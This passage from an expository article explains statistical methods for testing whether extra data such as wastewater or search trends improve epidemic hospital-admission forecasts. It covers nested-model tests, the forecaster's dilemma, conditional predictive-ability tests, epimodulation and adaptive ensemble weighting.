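Two models can therefore be equally accurate even when the extra data contain useful information. As a rough rule for least squares with independent errors, estimating $p$ extra coefficients from $n$ training examples raises the squared error by a fraction $p/n$. Fitting three wastewater coefficients to 100 weeks of data raises it by about 3%. If wastewater could remove 3% of the baseline's squared error, the two effects would cancel and the models would be equally accurate. *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons* (Clark and McCracken, 2009) develops tests for this situation, in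 which the extra coefficients are nonzero but so small that the simpler model is expected to forecast just as well.

Rossi distinguishes a model's accuracy with the true coefficients from its accuracy with estimated ones. A researcher who wants to know whether wastewater contains information about future admissions should use the Clark–West test, which compares accuracy with the true coefficients. An agency choosing which forecast to publish needs the ordinary loss difference, because its forecasts have to use estimated coefficients. Rossi applies the Clark–West adjustment in the fluctuation test when one model is a special case of the other, so a window can be significant even if the augmented model's forecasts were no more accurate in it. The adjustment works only for squared error, and there is no equally simple version for the weighted interval score (WIS).

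### Search data in hundreds of overlapping windows

The October 2026 study by Velichko and Mahmoud illustrates both the value and the limits of overlapping windows. They tested eight pairs, each made up of a search term and a COVID-19 or policy series, in both directions. For example, they tested whether searches improved forecasts of cases and whether cases improved forecasts of searches. Every test used the same kind of decision-tree model, with 14 days of past values and forecast horizons of 1 to 14 days.

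Each 400-day window shared 399 days with the next and contained 150 scored forecast dates. The table gives results for five of the US pairs. A negative change means the error was lower with the added series.

| Search term | Paired series | Change in error from adding searches | Windows in which searches helped | Change in error in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "loss of smell" | Cases | −9.9% | 64% | +1.8% |
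| "covid vaccine" | Vaccinations | −2.5% | 58% | +15.8% |
| "lockdown" | Strictness of policy | −0.9% | 73% | +22.7% |
| "covid test" | Test positivity | +7.0% | 18% | −1.9% |
| "flu" | Cases | +15.0% | 35% | +24.5% |

The 9.9% gain for "loss of smell" is the best of 16 results, and in 11 of the 16 the average error was higher with the added series, so some of the gain may be luck. Because the windows overlap, Velichko and Mahmoud treat the 64% (about 530 of 828 windows) as a measure of how persistent the gain was, and they did not run a significance test.

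The "lockdown" row shows why the size of the gain should be reported along with the share of favourable windows. Searches for "lockdown" helped more often than any others in the table, but reduced the error by less than 1%.

The gain in a single window can be much larger than the average. In the window from 15 July 2021 to 18 August 2022, adding data on searches for loss of smell cut the error of 14-day case forecasts by 35%, compared with 18% across all windows. Velichko and Mahmoud chose this window as a typical example of those in which search data reduced the error. Under their design, the scored forecasts run only from about March to early August 2022, so the 35% reduction is based on far fewer than 400 days of forecasts.

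Adding searches for "covid test" made forecasts of test positivity worse on average, but it had a positive effect in 72% of windows by Velichko and Mahmoud's other measure, which is based on entropy. That measure combines how evenly the errors were spread over 16 ranges of values with how much that spread changed between the 1-day and 14-day horizons. On a combined ranking from 0 to 100, "covid test" scored 98, just behind "loss of smell" at 100.

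An agency that chose its data by that ranking would add a series that increased its error by 7%. The entropy measure can detect that searches change the pattern of errors, but spreading errors more evenly doesn't by itself make a forecast better. Searches for "flu" also had a positive effect on the measure in 58% of windows, but they made case forecasts 15% worse. Velichko and Mahmoud included that pair to check for nonspecific effects, and they don't count its result as evidence that flu searches help predict COVID-19.

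They fixed the eight pairs and the model settings before the final analysis, which limits the scope for picking favourable results. This protection is only partial because the pairs came from their earlier exploratory study of search and COVID-19 data. They also used an archive of COVID-19 data from August 2024, so the models received values that may have been corrected since the forecast dates. They apparently left no gap between the fitting and scoring dates. If so, the last fitting examples for the 14-day horizon include outcomes that nobody would have known on the first scored dates. This affects both models, so it probably matters more for their accuracy than for the difference between them.

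### From one window to the next wave

A well-run comparison in one window can show that a particular model forecast better with the extra data than without it during those weeks, and by how much. If the test accounted for correlation and any searching, the comparison can also show that luck is an unlikely explanation.

A gain inside one evaluation window can't establish why the extra data helped. A window that covers one winter also covers that winter's variant, testing rules and news coverage, and any of these might explain the gain. It also can't show that the gain will last, because the relation between the extra data and the forecast target may change as soon as the window ends. The gain may also shrink if the baseline improves, for example because hospitals report more promptly in the next wave.

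Fixing the window beforehand avoids the search problem. The agency could commit in writing to scoring its two-week forecasts by WIS from the first week admissions exceed 200 until they fall below 200 again. It must do this before seeing any loss differences. With only one window to test, the threshold falls from 3.012 to 1.96. For a 30-week window and the earlier $\hat{\sigma}$ of 4.6, the smallest significant gain falls from 2.5 admissions to 1.6.

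The plan should also set the date that divides the record into fitting and scoring periods. *Forecast Evaluation Tests* (Smetanina, 2018) describes how the results of standard tests can depend arbitrarily on this split. A researcher who starts scoring in October instead of July may reach a different conclusion from the same data. If the agency hasn't fixed the date in advance, it should at least report the results for several dates.

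Only further waves can show whether the gain carries over. The simplest analysis treats each wave as one observation. If the two models were equally good and the waves independent, the model with the extra data would have about a 6% chance (1 in 16) of scoring better in four out of four waves, and about a 3% chance of doing so in five out of five.

The sizes of the gains provide more information than the count. Suppose wastewater data reduced the average error by 6, 4, 1 and 5 admissions in four waves. The mean reduction is 4, with a standard error of about 1.1, so it is significant at the 5% level even with only four waves. If the data had instead increased the error by 3 admissions in the last wave, the mean reduction would be 2 with a standard error of 2, and the agency could not rule out that wastewater data made no difference on average.

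## Whether the helpful periods can be recognised in advance

Even a gain that recurs in every wave may be hard to use. If wastewater data improve forecasts only in surges, the agency must either recognise a surge on the forecast date or use the data every week and accept any loss of accuracy at other times.

In the earlier 100-week example, the data cut the error by 5 admissions in good weeks and increased it by 1 in the others, so a warning rule can help without being very accurate. If a share $p$ of its warnings are right, using the data after a warning cuts the error by $5p - (1-p) = 6p - 1$ admissions on average, which is positive if more than one warning in six is right. But if the data increased the error by 5 in the other weeks, more than half the warnings would have to be right.

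### How researchers label phases

The published results by phase don't show whether such a rule is possible, because McDonald and colleagues labelled each forecast by the trend on the date being forecast. For example, a 21-day forecast made on 1 October counts as rising if cases grew by at least 25% between 15 and 22 October, which nobody could know on 1 October.

Adiga and colleagues fitted their straight segments to the whole admissions series, using software that looks for breakpoints, the dates where the slope changes. Suppose a segment counts as a surge if admissions rise by more than 20% from its start to its end. If weekly admissions are 100, 102, 101, 108, 135 and 180, the period looks like a plateau in the fourth week, when admissions are 8% above the first week's. Two weeks later, the software would probably put a breakpoint at the third week, and the fourth week would become part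 of a surge.

Some researchers label the phases of an epidemic by eye, when they can already see what happened next. In *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023), the epidemic curves of US states were sorted by hand into five phases, from exponential increase to exponential decline.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Labels based on outcomes can also make a bad forecast look good. Suppose admissions are 100 today. In one case out of four they rise to 150 within a month, and otherwise they stay at 100. Nothing known today indicates which will happen. The table gives the average error of two simple forecasts.

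| Forecast | All weeks | Weeks before a surge | Other weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100 | 12.5 | 50 | 0 |
| Always 150 | 37.5 | 0 | 50 |

The forecast of 150 has three times the error of the other forecast overall and contains no information about when a surge will come, yet it has no error if the tester scores only the surges.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrate the problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, using simulated outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. They compared a forecast that made the best use of the available information with one that deliberately added 2.5 to it. The first forecast had the lower mean absolute error over all outcomes (0.64 against 2.51), but the exaggerated forecast had the lower error over the largest 5% (1.16 against 1.35). The same reversal occurred when they scored whole probability distributions. It disappeared when outcomes were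 easy to predict, but epidemics are not easy to predict several weeks ahead.

Keeping all the weeks and sorting them into rising, flat and falling groups doesn't solve this. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that separating forecasts by outcome is enough to bias the evaluation. McDonald and colleagues' forecasts were too low in upswings, but even ideal forecasts would tend to be, because weeks when cases turned out unexpectedly high end up in the rising group.

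A comparison of forecasts with and without extra data can suffer from the same bias. If adding wastewater data only raised every forecast by 10%, the data would seem to help in surges and hurt in declines. In Virginia, the vector autoregression's intervals contained more of the outcomes than ARIMA's in all three phases, so a tendency to forecast high can't explain its whole advantage.

A hospital that cares mostly about high admissions can use a score that emphasises them without discarding any weeks. One option that Lerch and colleagues discuss is

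$$\int w(z)\,\big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that admissions will be at most $z$, and $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if $y \le z$ and 0 otherwise. Setting the weight $w(z)$ to 1 above 200 admissions and 0 below makes the score depend only on what the forecast implies about levels above 200. A model that always predicts 300 is then penalised in every quiet week. In the simulation, a score of this kind restored the correct ranking, with scores of 0.018 for the best forecast and 0.575 for the exaggerated one.

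### Giacomini and White's conditional test

Sorting forecasts by something known on the forecast date avoids the dilemma. For example, the agency could compare the two models in weeks when wastewater levels had just risen by 20% or more. That comparison would include false alarms as well as real surges.

Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, turned this idea into a formal test. Write $d_{t+h}$ for the loss difference of a forecast made in week $t$, and $\mathcal{F}_t$ for everything known in that week. The null hypothesis is

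$$E[\,d_{t+h} \mid \mathcal{F}_t\,] = 0$$

The null hypothesis of a conditional test is that nothing known today helps predict which model will do better. The Diebold–Mariano test only tests whether the loss difference averages zero over the whole record.

Nobody can check everything in $\mathcal{F}_t$, so the tester picks a few items and puts them in a list, $z_t$. The agency might use a constant and a warning that equals 1 if wastewater has just risen and 0 otherwise. If the null hypothesis is true, the products $m_t = z_t d_{t+h}$ average zero. The test statistic measures how far their average, $\bar{m}$, is from zero over $n$ forecasts:

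$$T = n\,\bar{m}'\,\hat{\Omega}^{-1}\,\bar{m}$$

$\hat{\Omega}$ estimates the variance of the products. For horizons longer than one week, it also includes their covariances across neighbouring weeks. With two items in the list, the result is significant at the 5% level if $T$ exceeds 5.99.

Suppose the warning is on in 30 of 100 weeks. Adding wastewater data improves one-week forecasts by an average of 3 admissions in those weeks and worsens them by an average of 0.5 in the other 70. The weekly loss differences have a standard deviation of 5 in both groups. The average gain over all 100 weeks is 0.55, and the Diebold–Mariano statistic is only about 1. But $T$ is about 8.6, so the conditional test detects a difference that the Diebold–Mariano test misses.

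The test also leads to a rule for choosing the next forecast. The agency regresses past loss differences on $z_t$ to predict the next difference. In this example, the prediction is −0.5 without a warning and +3 with one, so the agency would use the wastewater data only when the warning is on. It should check these predictions as well as $T$, because $T$ can also be large when one model is always better.

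The result depends heavily on which signals the agency lists. The test may find nothing if the list omits the signal that matters, and including many useless signals makes a useful one harder to detect. The test also needs a long record. In simulations based on about 30 years of monthly data, it detected a correlation of 0.15 to 0.2 between one loss difference and the next a little more than half the time. With two years of weekly forecasts, it would detect such a correlation less often.

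In *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, Zhu and Timmermann (2020) raise a more basic objection. They prove that the null hypothesis cannot be true if forecasters refit their models on a moving window of fixed length, as the test assumes. Giacomini and White's algebra makes this plausible. With squared error, two different forecasts have equal expected accuracy only if the expected outcome lies exactly halfway between them, which is very unlikely to happen every week.

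If the null hypothesis is false from the start, rejecting it isn't strong evidence that the agency can reduce forecast error by choosing between its models. A better check is to apply the selection rule to later weeks and measure how much it reduces the error.

### A gain at the peak without new data

A rule might also work for a reason unrelated to the extra data. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, improved forecasts around epidemic peaks without adding any data. Their method, epimodulation, accounts for the fact that an epidemic runs out of people to infect. It multiplies each forecast by a factor that shrinks as predicted admissions accumulate:

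$$\tilde{y}_{t+k} = \hat{y}_{t+k}\,e^{-\theta\,(\text{total forecast admissions up to } t+k)}$$

If a model predicts 100, 120, 144 and 173 admissions for the next four weeks and $\theta$ is 0.001, the adjusted forecasts are about 90, 96, 100 and 101. The adjustment turns steady growth of 20% a week into a curve that levels off. Gibson and colleagues estimated $\theta$ on each forecast date from the errors of earlier forecasts.

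The method was applied to three standard models of COVID-19 admissions in US states and territories from October 2020 to September 2023. The table gives the reduction in mean absolute error.

| Model | All forecasts | First Omicron wave | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 10.0% | 19.0% | 3.9% | 12.3% |
| Holt–Winters (extrapolates the recent trend) | 12.5% | 23.3% | 5.7% | 15.2% |
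| Spline (extends a smooth curve) | 8.2% | 19.8% | −2.0% | 11.3% |

The average reduction was 10.2% overall and 20.7% in the first Omicron wave, from January to March 2022. By a rough calculation, those two months accounted for 6% of the forecast dates but almost half of ARIMA's total gain.

ARIMA is known to do poorly at peaks because it tends to continue the recent trend, so anything that pulls its forecasts down at the right time will help. Even if adding wastewater data had cut ARIMA's error by 20% in the same wave, that would not have shown that the data gave early warning. To find out whether wastewater data adds more than a downward correction at the peak, an agency should apply epimodulation to both the baseline and the augmented model, then compare them again.

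Gibson and colleagues chose the period for the 20.7% figure in hindsight, because it contained the largest wave. Most of the period came after the peak, so admissions mostly fell during it. This favours epimodulation, which can only lower a forecast. The 10.2% figure covers every forecast date, so it isn't affected by this choice.

Epimodulation was mostly harmless away from peaks, so forecasters could use it all the time. If an extra data series were also mostly harmless when it didn't help, forecasters wouldn't need a rule for recognising the helpful periods in advance.

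### Refitting and reweighting

Refitting on a short training window lets a model follow a changing relationship, but only after a delay. With a four-week horizon and a window of 12 weekly training examples, the model trains only on examples from before the change for the first four weeks. After ten weeks, half the examples are still from before it.

Another option is to let the coefficients drift, for example with $\gamma_t = \gamma_{t-1} + u_t$, where $u_t$ is a small random change each week. The forecaster has to decide how large those changes can be, because the model adapts slowly if they are too small and fits noise if they are too large. Jewell and colleagues found the latter when they let the effect of mobility vary freely every month.

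Forecasters can also run several models and give more weight to those that have done well recently. Ray, Brooks and colleagues tested this at the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022). They fixed their methods by May 2021 and evaluated them on new forecasts until March 2022. Some teams' models went from among the best to among the worst within a few weeks, which makes recent scores a poor guide. Ray and colleagues judged the plain median of all forecasts a good choice when performance is this unstable. They found that weights could help when some forecasters had a stable record of good performance, and the Hub adopted weights for its forecasts of deaths in November 2021.

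The weights were calculated from vintage data, the figures available when each forecast was made, because later corrections can change which model appears to have been best. An ensemble that learns from corrected data can therefore look more accurate than it would have been in real time.

Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*, report better results for adaptive weights. They combined ten models of US cases over three waves using methods from the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler must divide attempts between slot machines with unknown payouts. These methods give more weight to models that have done well but keep some on the others in case conditions change. Three of the adaptive versions had the lowest average weighted interval score (WIS), but central forecasts improved less clearly and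 simple averages remained competitive in several settings.

This is modest evidence for adaptive weights. Karami and colleagues used finalised data and only six forecast dates per wave for each of their two designs. They also based the weights on how well the models matched the data they were fitted to, rather than on how well they had forecast.

An equal average of the forecasts with and without extra data requires no judgement about the phase. If the baseline predicts 240 admissions, the augmented model predicts 180 and 200 occur, the errors are 40 and 20, but the average forecast of 210 is off by 10. The average's error cannot exceed the mean of the two models' errors. The same is true of the WIS if the forecaster averages the two models' quantiles level by level. In the 100-week example, averaging would keep at least half of the 5-admission gain in good weeks and limit the loss in other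 weeks to half an admission.

England's Omicron BA.4/5 wave in 2022 offers some support for this. According to *Real-time COVID-19 hospital admissions forecasting with leading indicators and ensemble methods* (2023), models with leading indicators predicted too few admissions while the wave was growing, and models using only past admissions predicted too many. In every period, every combination of models had a better interval score than any individual model. Weighting the models by their scores gave almost the same result as a plain average.

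### Retraining after each wave in Japan

Susuta, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *A Forecast Model for COVID-19 Spread Trends Using Blog and GPS Data*, compared a fixed model with an adaptive one for forecasting infections in the Greater Tokyo area. Both models used smartphone locations and the frequency of words in blog posts about COVID-19 to forecast the fifth, sixth and seventh waves at least seven days ahead. The researchers fitted the fixed model to data from June 2020 to May 2021. For the adaptive model, they chose new words and movement patterns for each wave and estimated new coefficients from the previous two waves.

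| Measure | Fixed model | Adaptive model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (log scale) | 2.360 | 2.012 |
| Days with the correct trend, up or down | 77.4% | 89.0% |

Updating the model reduced the error by 15%, but the forecasts were still too inaccurate for an agency to plan hospital beds with. The model predicted the natural logarithm of infections, so an error of 2.012 means being wrong by a factor of about 7.5.

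The 89% is also less useful than it sounds, because the trend labels depend on later values that were not available on the forecast date. Susuta and colleagues labelled trends using the complete series of forecasts and outcomes, with a procedure that ignores changes lasting less than 28 days.

They also set the boundaries between waves in hindsight. For real-time use, they propose keeping the old model until cases have risen or fallen for 28 days in a row. Cases that doubled every week would rise 16-fold before this rule confirmed a new wave.

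The results suggest why a model needs updating and why updating may not be enough. Bloggers used the word for "spread" less after January 2022 even though infections were much higher, which made the fixed model less accurate. The adaptive model replaced its words, but what it learned from the fifth and sixth waves did not carry over well to the seventh, when it predicted too many infections. Bloggers used the word for "positive", which raised the forecasts, about as often as before, but less often used the words that lowered them.

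Neither model used past case counts, so the comparison is evidence only that adapting helps a model built on blogs and phone data. It can't show whether those data would improve an autoregressive baseline.

### When switching arrives too late

A switching rule based on recent scores has an unavoidable delay, because the agency can't score a four-week forecast until four weeks later. Suppose it uses wastewater data whenever they helped on average in the latest four forecasts it can score. When a helpful stretch begins, the rule misses the first four weeks. When the stretch ends, the rule keeps using the data for another seven. With a gain of 5 admissions in helpful weeks and a loss of 1 in others, the totals are:

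| Length of helpful stretch | Total gain with perfect timing | Total gain with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 20 | −7 |
| 8 weeks | 40 | 13 |
| 20 weeks | 100 | 73 |

These figures assume no noise. In real data, a few lucky weeks would also switch the rule on by mistake.

A data source's recent advantage is a good guide to whether it will keep helping if the cause of that advantage lasts much longer than the delay before forecasts can be scored. For instance, when free testing ends and case counts become unreliable, wastewater data might improve case forecasts for many months. But an advantage that comes from a two-week lead at the start of a surge may be over before the agency has scored the first forecast that benefited.

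The agency can check whether past loss differences help predict later ones by correlating differences that are one full horizon apart. Shorter gaps are misleading because the forecast periods overlap. If the correlation is 0.8 after one week and shrinks by the same factor each week, it is 0.41 after four weeks, so the latest loss difference explains only about 17% of the variation in the one four weeks later. If the one-week correlation is 0.5, the four-week correlation is about 0.06.

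Economists have also had trouble recognising in advance when extra data will help. Rossi cites evidence that the indicators that could have helped predict the 2007–09 recession differed from those that help in normal times. Most models that had predicted stock returns well in the past, particularly during the oil shock of the early 1970s, later did worse than a simple historical average. A forecaster who picks models by their record may therefore choose ones suited only to the previous crisis.

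To catch a short helpful period, the agency needs a signal that is available immediately. Adiga and colleagues' rolling version of Granger's test is a candidate because, unlike their phase labels, it needs only the latest 10 to 16 weeks of data. They did not check whether forecasts with wastewater were more accurate after the test had found a lead. Anyone could check this with their published data by using the wastewater terms only when the test finds a lead, then comparing those forecasts with forecasts that always use the terms, forecasts that never use them, and the average of the two.
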